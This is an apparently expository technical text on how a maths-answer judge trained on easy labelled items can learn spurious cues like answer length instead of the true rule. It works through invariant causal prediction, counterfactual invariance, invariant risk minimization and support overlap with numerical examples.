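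Case (a) is closest to the running example. Case (b) is easy to mistake for it, because a change in the mix also changes how well length predicts the label. If valid and invalid answers are each short as often as in the easy band, but the share of valid answers falls from 60% to 20%, short answers are correct 48% of the time instead of 85%, and long ones 8% instead of 35%. The odds ratio distinguishes the two cases. It stays at about 10 in case (b), because it depends only on how often valid and invalid answers are short, but it changes in case (a). So if the percentage-point gap between short and long answers changes between bands but the odds ratio does not, the mix of answers has probably changed. Real data will often combine the two cases, as the hard band in the first example did.

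As an example of case (d), suppose a school exercise may skip a routine step and still count as correct, while a research proof with the same gap counts as incorrect. Even a judge that has learned the school standard perfectly will apply the wrong standard to research proofs, and no amount of easy data will reveal the mismatch. Arjovsky notes that arbitrary interventions on the label's own equation make prediction impossible. Peters and colleagues describe a version of their test that tolerates such interventions in a few environments, but it does not help a developer when the affected environments are the unlabelled ones.

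Sometimes the developer can turn case (d) into case (b) by having each question state the standard of proof it requires. The standard is then part of the content, and the same steps judged by the same standard may get the same label at every difficulty. The easy set would have to include some questions with the strict standard.

### Why noise is a problem for yes/no labels

The effect of noise in case (c) depends on the type of label. Suppose annotators give marks out of 10, and an answer with one small gap gets 7 on average at every difficulty. The marks have a standard deviation of 0.5 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so 7 is still the best prediction on hard questions, though its expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 4.

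Arjovsky's theory allows for this. He counts an intervention as valid if it leaves the label's mean given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the variance within a finite range, since the amount of noise does not affect the best prediction. The method of Peters and colleagues makes the stricter assumption that the errors have the same distribution in every environment, so with enough data it would reject even the true causes of these marks.

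With yes/no labels, one cannot change the noise and keep the mean. If "correct" is 1 and "incorrect" is 0, the mean label is the probability of "correct", and a probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Suppose annotators record the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever label is right. Then

$$P(\text{recorded correct} \mid V) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,P(\text{correct} \mid V).$$

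If the label-noise rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones, the share of valid answers recorded as "correct" falls from 95% to 70%, and the share of invalid answers recorded as "correct" rises from 5% to 30%. Arjovsky's definition of an invariant predictor for discrete labels requires these probabilities to be the same on easy and hard questions, so the true rule fails. A judge that ignores the answer passes if half of the answers are valid in both bands, because half of the recorded labels are then "correct" at either level of noise.

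This kind of noise doesn't change which verdict is best, because "correct" is still the more likely label for a valid answer and "incorrect" for an invalid one. It does make the judge's confidence too high, since a judge that learned to be 95% sure from easy labels will now match the recorded label only 70% of the time. Uneven errors are a bigger problem. If annotators overlook the flaw in 60% of invalid hard answers, a judge that follows the rule will disagree with the labels on most invalid answers and be right each time. Poor agreement with noisy hard labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge has learned the cue.

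Arjovsky proves a bound that shows how these quantities combine. Let $\delta_{\text{ERR}}$ be the largest expected training loss at any value of the features, $\delta_{\text{INV}}$ the largest difference between environments in the label's distribution given the features (measured by total variation distance), and $C$ the largest possible loss. Then

$$\text{test loss} \le \delta_{\text{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\text{INV}}.$$

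Suppose a judge follows the rule, and the loss is 1 for each disagreement with the recorded label. Then $\delta_{\text{ERR}}$ is 0.05 and $\delta_{\text{INV}}$ is $0.95 - 0.70 = 0.25$. The bound is 0.30, which equals the judge's rate of disagreement on hard items.

In a footnote to the theorem, Arjovsky explains that he limits the loss at every feature value instead of on average because some feature values have noisier labels, and the test data may contain more of these harder examples. This suggests that the noise in case (c) could reflect a change in the mix of errors. Suppose annotators overlook 2% of blatant errors and 20% of subtle ones at every difficulty. If 90% of the errors in easy answers are blatant but only 10% of those in hard answers are, annotators will pass 3.8% of invalid easy answers and 18.2% of invalid hard ones. The labelling seems to get noisier, as in case (c), when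 "invalid" is the only description of the content, but if blatant and subtle errors are separate categories, only the mix has changed, as in case (b).

A finer description of the content can restore a stable relation, but it leaves fewer easy items that match any given hard one. The finest possible description is the entire text. Arjovsky argues that if people label items by the same process everywhere, the probability of each label given the whole input is the same in every environment. This is true for difficulty bands but not much use, because each item belongs to only one band, so no text has labels in two bands to compare. The developer has to choose a level of description at which easy and hard items overlap, and that choice depends on what they know about the subject.

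The other kind of noise in case (c) comes from the model. The labels may be perfect, but the model may classify the steps correctly 95% of the time on easy answers and 70% on hard ones. If half of the answers are valid, then the answers it classifies as valid are correct at the same rates. These numbers match those for careless annotators, but the remedy is a more capable model instead of better labels.

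Misreading also makes the cue more useful to the model. In the earlier example, 60% of the easy answers are valid, and we assume here that the model's misreadings are unrelated to length. When a model that is right 95% of the time reads an answer as valid, the answer is correct with probability 0.99 if it is short and 0.91 if it is long. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.56. The weaker model therefore gains much more from using length, and ordinary training rewards it for doing so.

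### Counterfactual invariance

A relation can be stable even if the developer does not want it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that learn from human preferences. Its causal diagram includes an arrow from features such as length directly to the human's label, because these features may bias annotators. Suppose annotators of maths answers favoured short ones to the same degree at every difficulty. The recorded label would then depend on validity and length in the same way in every difficulty band. Invariant causal prediction could return length along with validity, and this would be correct, because length would be a cause of the recorded label.

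Counterfactual invariance deals with this by having the developer name the unwanted property in advance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as follows. Let $Z$ be the cue, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have resulted if the cue had taken the value $z$ and all else had been equal. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability one,

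$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

A maths judge with this property gives the same verdict on an argument whether its author wrote it in ten lines or padded it to forty.

Ordinary data sets contain only one version of each answer, so nobody can check directly whether a model meets the definition. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that any counterfactually invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on how the labels arose.

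In natural language inference, the label causes the content, because crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Suppose half of the sentences are contradictions, and 80% of the contradictions contain a negation, compared with 20% of the rest. A perfect classifier that does not use negation will still label 80% of the sentences with a negation as contradictions, and 20% of those without. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that it relies on the cue. Its predictions do not vary with negation among sentences with the same true label, so the right test is whether the prediction is independent of the cue given the label, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

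With maths answers, the annotator reads each answer before labelling it, so the content causes the label. Suppose half of the answers are valid regardless of length, but lenient markers accept all of the short ones, while strict markers accept only the valid long ones. A judge that follows validity accepts half of the short answers and half of the long ones, so it passes the simpler test, $f(X) \perp Z$. But among answers labelled "correct", it accepts half of the short ones and all of the long ones, so it would fail the test that suits natural language inference.

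The lenient markers are an example of confounding, in which an outside factor influences both the cue and the label. The right test is different if the association comes from selection, as when a developer keeps only the items that people label confidently. Veitch and colleagues show that the right test is then $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, even though the content causes the label, provided that there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious. So before choosing a test, the developer has to know why the cue and the label are associated, as well as whether the content causes the label or the reverse.

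A judge can pass the right test without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose half of the answers of each length are valid, and a judge accepts valid short answers and invalid long ones. It accepts half of each group, so it satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$, but changing an answer from short to long, or the reverse, without changing its validity would flip the judge's verdict.

The simpler test can also fail a good judge. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the content the cue does not affect is statistically independent of the cue, and they name this assumption as their main limitation. The running example violates the assumption because valid answers tend to be shorter. A judge that follows validity accepts 85% of short easy answers and 35% of long ones, so penalizing that difference would push the judge away from the rule.

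Under their theorem about new domains, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best one when the association between cue and label changes, provided the share of each label stays the same. Harder questions usually have a smaller share of correct answers, so a developer cannot apply the theorem to difficulty without adjusting for that change.

### What happens when the test doesn't match the data

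Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the language model BERT with a penalty for violating one pattern or the other. In one experiment, the model had to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and the cue was whether the review was positive. The category influences what people write, so the label causes the content, and the matching penalty compares reviews with the same label. That penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

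MNLI is a natural language inference data set in which negation again predicts contradiction. On this data set, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and cue, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The mismatched penalty did not improve on training without a penalty.

These experiments require the developer to know the cue and measure it. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) ask what should stay constant across environments when the cue is unknown and only the environment is recorded. They find that the answer again depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the content, the features should have the same distribution in every environment among items with the same label. If the content causes the label and a hidden factor influences both the cue and the label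 directly, the features should have the same overall distribution in every environment. If the hidden factor instead influences the label only through the content, the distribution of the label given the features should be the same in every environment.

With difficulty bands as environments, the maths judge fits the last description, since difficulty affects the label only through validity. Peters and colleagues test this same condition. Demanding the same overall distribution across bands instead would require the judge to accept equal shares of easy and hard answers. If 60% of easy answers and 45% of hard ones are valid, its error rates in the two bands must then add up to at least 15%.

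Wang and Veitch show the harm a mismatch can do in an example small enough to inspect fully. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. A stable feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while a cue $X_2$ agrees with it 80% to 95% of the time in four training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The share of each label also varies between the training environments. They compare invariant risk minimization, a training objective that seeks features for which one classifier is best in every environment, with a variant that first reweights the data to make the label shares equal. A positive score in the table means the model predicts $+1$.

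| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Label causes content: standard | Label causes content: reweighted | Content causes label: standard | Content causes label: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

When the label causes the content, the standard version still relies heavily on the cue, and its predictions would be right on only 42.5% of test items. The reweighted version follows $X_1$ and reaches the best possible 75%. When $X_1$ causes the label, the standard version follows $X_1$, while the reweighted version learns nothing and gives every item a score of zero.

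Reweighting fails there because it disturbs the only stable relation. Before reweighting, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in all four environments. Afterwards, it agrees about 61% of the time in two of them and 72% in the other two, leaving no stable feature for the method to keep. Developers routinely balance labels when preparing data, and they might well do so within each difficulty band because harder questions have fewer correct answers. If the labels are noisy and the content causes them, balancing them can make the true rule look like a spurious cue.

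## When labelled easy data can tell the rule from the cue

Labels on easy items can distinguish the rule from the cue if the developer knows which difficulty band each label came from and the cue is more reliable in some bands than in others. Once the bands are merged, the rule and the cue can fit the labels equally well, however many labels there are.

### Two bands and two features

Suppose half of the answers in each band are correct, and the maths judge can use two features. The first is whether it reads the steps as valid, which agrees with the label 85% of the time in both bands. The second is length, where short suggests "correct" and long suggests "incorrect". Length agrees with the label 95% of the time in the easiest band and 80% in the next. Among answers with the same label, the two features are independent.

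If the developer pools equal numbers of answers from the two bands, length agrees with the label on 87.5% of them. The pooled items divide as follows.

| | Length agrees with label | Length disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agrees with label | 74.4% | 10.6% |
| Reading disagrees with label | 13.1% | 1.9% |

The two features point in opposite directions on about 24% of the items, and length is right on 55% of those. With $r = 1$ for a reading of "valid" and $-1$ for "invalid", and $c = 1$ for a short answer and $-1$ for a long one, the best prediction from the pooled data is

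$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} = 1.73\,r + 1.95\,c,$$

where the weights are $\ln(0.85/0.15)$ and $\ln(0.875/0.125)$. Length has the larger weight, so it decides every conflict. Ordinary training therefore produces a judge whose verdicts are the same as those of a judge that looks only at length. It scores 87.5% on the training data, 2.5 points more than it would by following its reading.

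When length agrees with the label on only half of the hard items, this judge is right on 50% of them. A judge that followed the reading would still be right on 85%, provided the model reads hard answers as accurately as easy ones. Length and the reading conflict on half of the hard items. The length-following judge makes most of its errors there, getting 85% of those items wrong.

The outcome depends on how the labels are split across the bands. If less than a third came from the easiest band, length would match fewer than 85% of the labels, and ordinary training would favour the reading over length. Developers who collect whatever is cheapest to label will tend to have a larger share from that band.

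### What the comparison reveals

Keeping the bands apart makes the difference between the features plain.

| | Easiest band | Next band | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with the reading | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Label agrees with length | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Long answers read as valid that are correct | 23% | 59% | 45% |

The last row concerns a judge that uses both features. In the easiest band, it should reject a long answer that it reads as valid, but in the next band it should accept such an answer. No single way of combining the features is best in both bands, whereas a judge that uses only the reading should treat it the same way in every band. With 100 labelled answers per band, the margin of error on the 15-point change in the cue is about 9 points, so the developer would probably notice the change.

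Invariant causal prediction would still return nothing here, because both bands have the same share of correct answers. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two demands on the environments that people often lump together as "diversity". The environments must make a set of variables look unstable if it contains an effect of the label, and also if it omits one of the label's direct causes. The example fails the second demand, because without the reading, the label is a coin toss with the same odds in both bands. Someone who wants good verdicts rather than a list of causes can take the most predictive stable set, which here is the reading.

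### The same labels with the bands merged

Now suppose the developer shuffles the items and loses the record of which band each one came from. Only the pooled percentages remain, and a rival story fits them exactly. In the rival story, length is the stable feature and agrees with the label 87.5% of the time in both bands, while the reading agrees 95% of the time in one band and 75% in the other. The share of items on which both features agree with the label is then

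$$\tfrac12(0.95 \times 0.875) + \tfrac12(0.75 \times 0.875) = 0.744,$$

as before, and the other three shares match too. Under the original story the judge should follow its reading on hard items, and under the rival it should follow length. Collecting more labels would only pin down the same four percentages more precisely.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is a general problem. Take any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that comes from several environments, with some features $X_v$ whose relation to the label is stable and others $X_s$ whose relation is not. There is always a different set of supposedly stable features, including some of $X_s$, that generates exactly the same distribution. The proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be built up in more than one order. In the simplest case, where the label and the stable feature are single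 numbers,

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s),$$

so one can draw the cue first, then draw the label from the cue, and treat the true rule feature as a by-product of the two.

The theorem limits what anyone can learn from the pooled data alone. Outside knowledge can still help. For example, a developer who knows that shortening a proof cannot make it valid can reject the rival explanation based on length. But the developer has to think of length first, and the knowledge affects training only if somebody builds it into the procedure.

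Lin and colleagues use images of handwritten digits coloured red or green to demonstrate the problem. In the standard CMNIST data set, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They made a second data set, MCOLOR, in which colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments within each data set are pooled, the two data sets have the same distribution of shape, colour and label. In the test images, the feature whose agreement varied between environments (colour in CMNIST, shape in MCOLOR) agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

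| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, CMNIST (shape is stable) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training reached 86.4% and 86.3% accuracy on the two training sets, so its training accuracy could not show that it would fail on one and do well on the other. EIIL and LfF, which use the errors of a first model, also failed on one data set each. Only the method that was given the environments did reasonably well on both.

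### Is difficulty a good way to sort the items?

A developer without ready-made environments may still know something else about each item, such as when or where it was collected. Lin and colleagues call this an auxiliary variable $Z$. Their method learns to use $Z$ to sort items into environments so that unstable features look as unstable as possible. It then penalizes the model for using those features.

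They state two conditions on $Z$ in terms of $H(Y \mid \cdot)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the quantities after the bar. For every way $\rho$ of sorting items by $Z$, the stable features must satisfy

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

For every cue $X_s^k$, there must also be some sorting $\rho$ and some positive constant $C$ such that

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C.$$

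In words, $Z$ must add no information about the label once the rule feature is known, but must add some when only a cue is known. Under further assumptions, such as that every feature carries information of its own, these two conditions are sufficient for the method to find the stable features. They are also necessary, because the method drops some stable features if the first fails and includes a cue if the second fails.

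The two bands in the example meet both conditions. Knowing only an answer's length leaves 0.544 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing the band reduces this to 0.504 bits. Knowing the reading instead of the length leaves 0.610 bits, whether or not the band is known.

Sorting easy items into real difficulty bands may not help tell the rule from the cue, because the cue may be equally reliable in every band. For example, if length agreed with the label 90% of the time in every labelled band and failed only on hard items, comparing the bands would not expose it as a cue. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, call the requirement that every cue varies across the training environments "variation sufficiency", and point out that without it even known environments do not help.

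The rule can also fail the condition when the data are split by difficulty. Apart from noise that grows with difficulty, the likely cause is the model's reading, which may get worse as the mathematics gets harder. Suppose the reading agrees with the label 88% of the time in the easiest band and 82% in the next, instead of 85% in both. Knowing the band then reduces the uncertainty about the label, given the reading, from 0.610 to 0.605 bits. This change is much smaller than the cue's, and a tolerant method might miss it. But the condition allows no change at all, so a strict method with enough data would reject the reading along with the length.

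The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures difficulty. Lin and colleagues show that $Z$ can't be a direct cause or an effect of the label, and that the condition on stable features fails if the sorting is a one-to-one function of the label, or of the input and label together. A difficulty rating given in advance, such as a question's school grade, still qualifies. Sorting answers by whether a reference model judged them correctly uses the label, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

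In one experiment on real data, Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training on places outside Africa and testing on Africa. Sorting by location gave 66.1% accuracy and sorting by climate gave 62.5%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. They attribute the gap between location and climate to climate carrying information about the land cover itself. Another experiment is closer to easy-to-hard generalization, because the training data come from one end of an ordered scale and the test data from the other. They predicted the prices of houses relative to others built in the same year, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on houses built in the following 50 years. With the year of construction as $Z$, their method had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.45 for invariant risk minimization with five ten-year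 environments.

Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify the conditions on $Z$ without further assumptions. They suggest dropping $Z$ and assuming instead that the same signal, either the rule feature or the cue, is stronger in every environment. The running example violates this assumption, since length is stronger than the reading in the easiest band and weaker in the next. The developer also seems to need to know whether the rule feature or the cue is the stronger one. In both of the digit data sets, colour is the stronger signal in every environment, but it is the cue in one data set and the rule in the other.

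### Invariant risk minimization

When the environments are known, invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns the comparison between them into a training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a part $\Phi$ that computes features from the input and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

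The problem has two levels. The inner level requires that, given the features, no other classifier would have a lower loss in any single environment. The outer level minimizes total loss over the pairs of features and classifier that meet this requirement.

We can apply this to the maths judge by coding the label as $1$ for "correct" and $-1$ for "incorrect", keeping $r$ and $c$ as before, and using squared error as the loss. The best classifier for each choice of features is then a weighted sum of those features.

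| Features | Best prediction, easiest band | Best prediction, next band | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ | Yes |
| Length | $0.9c$ | $0.6c$ | No |
| Reading | $0.7r$ | $0.7r$ | Yes |
| Both | $0.22r + 0.76c$ | $0.54r + 0.37c$ | No |

The reading has the lower error of the two allowed options, 0.51 compared with 1, so IRM produces $0.7r$. Ordinary training produces $0.42r + 0.53c$, which has an error of 0.31 on the pooled data. On hard items where length is uninformative, its error rises to 0.87, while IRM's stays at 0.51.

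The example belongs to a family that Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, call two-bit environments. They prove that any two environments in this family with different cue reliabilities are enough for the full objective to exclude the cue.

The full objective is hard to optimize, because checking each constraint means solving another optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty. An obvious penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier in each environment, but this behaves badly near the right answer. As the features come to include less and less of the cue, the best classifier compensates by giving that small remainder an ever larger weight, so the penalty jumps when the cue finally disappears. Their practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole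 model as $\Phi$, fixes the classifier at the number 1, and measures a slope:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. For the judge from ordinary training, it is $-0.065$ in the easiest band, where the predictions are too small in magnitude, and $+0.065$ in the next, where they are too large. For $0.7r$, the slope is zero in both bands.

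The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and it has to be large in this example. The ordinary judge's slopes are so small that $0.7r$ beats it only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 48. Even with $\lambda$ at 1,000, the best weighted sum is still a compromise between the two, roughly $0.66r + 0.19c$. This judge's verdicts follow the reading, which has the larger weight, but its confidence still depends on length.

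### How many bands it takes

Real answers have many possible cues, and several unstable cues can combine into a stable one. Suppose the judge can measure the brevity and tidiness of an answer, each with random noise of variance 1. In the easiest band, brevity averages $+2$ for correct answers and $-2$ for incorrect ones, while tidiness averages $+1$ and $-1$. In the next band, brevity averages $\pm 1$ and tidiness $\pm 2$. Each cue's averages change between the bands, but the sum of the cues averages $\pm 3$ in both, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both and is right 98% of the time. A rule feature that averages $\pm 1$ with the same noise would be right only 84% of the time, so IRM would select the sum of the cues over the rule.

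Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version for data in which the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features with normally distributed noise. Let $d_e$ be the number of dimensions along which the unstable features can vary, and $E$ the number of training environments. If $E > d_e$, the solution to the IRM objective uses only the stable features, except in some degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the solution relies on unstable features. A permitted solution can use only unstable features and have a lower error than the rule. They expect $d_e$ to be much larger than $E$ for complex data. The same is probably true of written answers, which can vary in many ways, such as vocabulary, layout and tone.

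Cutting the difficulty scale into more bands adds no useful differences if the cues change steadily along the scale. In the example, a band halfway between the original two would then have brevity and tidiness both at $\pm 1.5$, and their sum would still be $\pm 3$. A third band would help if both cues averaged $\pm 1$ there, because the sum would drop to $\pm 2$. The developer might do better to vary something else as well, such as the source of the answers.

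Later work on other methods reaches similar conclusions. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small synthetic examples in which two candidate feature sets remain after two environments, and adding a third shows which is right. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires, among other conditions for identifying the stable features, that cues not exactly compensate for any stable features the model omits.

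Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of any one cue. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. If it is positive, and the differences between environments cover every direction in which the cues can vary, the amount of labelled data needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so a difference one third as large would take nine times as much.

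### Where the penalty departs from the objective

Even with enough bands, IRMv1 can settle on a predictor that the full objective forbids. Kamath and colleagues include a short derivation by Léon Bottou that shows when. Let $a$ be the correlation between the reading and the label, which is 0.7 when the reading is right 85% of the time. Consider predictors of the form $w_1 r + w_2 c$. Requiring the slope to be zero in two bands where the cue has different reliabilities gives

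$$2\,w_1 w_2\, a = w_2.$$

One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, meaning that the judge ignores the cue. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

which does use the cue. The square root is a real number only if $a^2$ is at least $\tfrac12$, and for the solution to use the cue at all the reading has to be right more than about 85.4% of the time.

The running example only narrowly avoids this problem. If the reading were right 86% of the time, the predictor $0.69r + 0.13c$ would have zero penalty. Its average squared error on the two labelled bands would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the reading alone, so IRMv1 would choose it however large $\lambda$ was. The more accurate the reading, the more this false solution relies on length. With logistic loss, a more common choice for yes/no labels, Kamath and colleagues find the same problem once the rule feature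 is right more than 92.3% of the time.

In one of the paper's examples, the rule feature is right 90% of the time and the cue 80% or 75%, depending on the environment, so ordinary training already puts more weight on the rule. The penalty does harm here, because IRMv1's limiting solution puts more weight on the cue than ordinary training does. When the cue reverses at test time and is right only 10% of the time, half the squared error is 0.38 for that solution, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the full objective. Adding environments does not help as long as the cue is right more than 72% of the time in all of them.

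In these two-feature cases, IRMv1's false solution still gives the rule feature the larger weight, so the judge's yes/no verdicts still follow the rule. Its confidence scores become less reliable, which is a problem for a developer who uses them to rank answers, but a smaller one than the 50% accuracy of the judge from ordinary training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes to remedy the same failure with multi-objective optimization, which balances several objectives against one another instead of adding them up with a fixed weight.

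### Finite data and large models

The calculations so far use exact percentages, but a developer has only samples. In a sample, the reading might agree with 85.3% of the labels in one band and 84.6% in the other, so it would fail the strict constraint. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the strict linear form of IRM finds the rule, and changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling noise. The method then predicted zero for every item. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this but lets the model rely more on the cue.

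Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings by looking at test-set results, which a developer without labels for the hard items can't do. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the coloured-digit experiment with random settings, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training overall. But when they chose among the trained models by performance on the training environments, the model they selected did notably worse on the test images than predicting zero every time.

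Testing features for stability instead of training with a penalty can wrongly reject stable features. Patel tried two natural designs for such a test that should have rejected truly stable feature sets 5% of the time. One rejected them 49% of the time and the other always did. Searching for stable features can also take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that with just two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Zhou and colleagues reach a related result under a different hardness assumption. Both results concern worst cases, and a developer with a short list of suspected cues can check them all.

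Large neural networks raise another problem because they can fit their training data perfectly. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Wald and colleagues that such a fit, called interpolation, rules out invariance. Part of the reason is that a network that reproduces every training label exactly has no error in any band, so with squared error the penalty's slopes are all zero whichever features the network used. Lin and colleagues also mention reports that IRM is less effective with large networks, which earlier work largely attributed to overfitting. A developer who fine-tunes a large model on a small set of easy labels faces this problem.

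### Stability that ends with the labelled bands

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even if a nonlinear judge looks stable in every labelled band, it may still follow the cue on hard items. They construct a model that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments. Everywhere else, it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained model would.

This model matches the ideal one on nearly all of the training data. The exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of unstable dimensions grows, and with 100 dimensions and a typical choice of region they would make up fewer than four items in a million, so the model's IRM penalty is also tiny. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every item falls outside the region, and if the cues are reversed there, the model is wrong almost every time. A maths judge like this would check the steps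 of any answer that resembled an easy one, but rely on length for any answer longer than those in its training set.

The theorem shows that such a model exists and scores almost the same on the objective as the ideal one, but not that training would find it. Norman and Meir also mention a contrasting 2023 result by Toyota and Fukumizu, that under suitable assumptions the IRM objective does lead to models that are robust across environments.

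Kamath and colleagues ask more directly when stability in some environments implies stability in the rest. They describe each environment by a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which could stand for difficulty. In their counterexample, the rule feature is right 90% of the time for every $\theta$ up to a quarter, while the cue gradually becomes less reliable. Above a quarter, the cue's reliability stays constant and the rule feature gets worse, until it is always wrong at $\theta = 1$. Although the probabilities change continuously throughout, labels from the whole lower quarter would not show that the rule feature later fails.

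They also prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full objective when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$. Analytic roughly means that the function's values over any short stretch determine its values everywhere. For the restricted form on which IRMv1 is based, their proof needs a continuous range of environments. A developer cannot confirm from the easy labels alone that the probabilities vary this smoothly with difficulty.

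## How far the rule carries to harder items

Even a judge that ignores length completely can learn a rule that works on easy answers but fails on hard ones. Easy labels constrain the rule only over the range of content that easy items contain. If hard questions call for arguments outside that range, several versions of the rule may fit every easy label but give different verdicts on the hard answers.

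### Rules that agree on every easy item

Suppose an answer is correct when the sum of two scores is above zero. One score rates the answer's calculations and the other rates how well it covers the possible cases, and either can be negative. Easy questions have few cases, so the coverage score stays between −1 and 1, while the calculation score is always 2 or 3 points above or below zero. A judge that adds the scores is right about every easy answer, and so is a judge that looks only at calculations, because the coverage score is too small to change the verdict. On a hard question with dozens of cases, an answer might score 2 for calculations and −5 for coverage. The judge that adds the scores rejects this answer, but the calculation-only judge accepts it.

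Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this problem for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The support of the rule features is the range of values that they can take. With $\mathcal{Z}^e$ for that range in environment $e$, the condition they call support overlap is

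$$\mathcal{Z}^{e} \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \text{training}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'} \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

For difficulty, this means any content in hard items must also occur somewhere in the labelled bands, though it may be much rarer there.

They prove that a guarantee is impossible without this condition if the rule features in the training data are bounded and a gap separates the two classes. For any deterministic learning algorithm, there is then an environment that obeys the true rule but where the algorithm makes more errors than label noise alone would cause. The gap leaves room for rival rules because the boundary can tilt within it without changing how any training example is classified. More labelled bands do not help if they all cover the same range.

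A developer might learn more from numerical labels than from verdicts. If annotators recorded the total score instead of a verdict, two easy answers that differed only in coverage would have different totals. A linear model could use that difference to estimate how much coverage counts, then extrapolate to a coverage score of −5, as long as the relation stays linear beyond the easy range. Ahuja and colleagues note that the corresponding guarantee for linear regression does not need support overlap.

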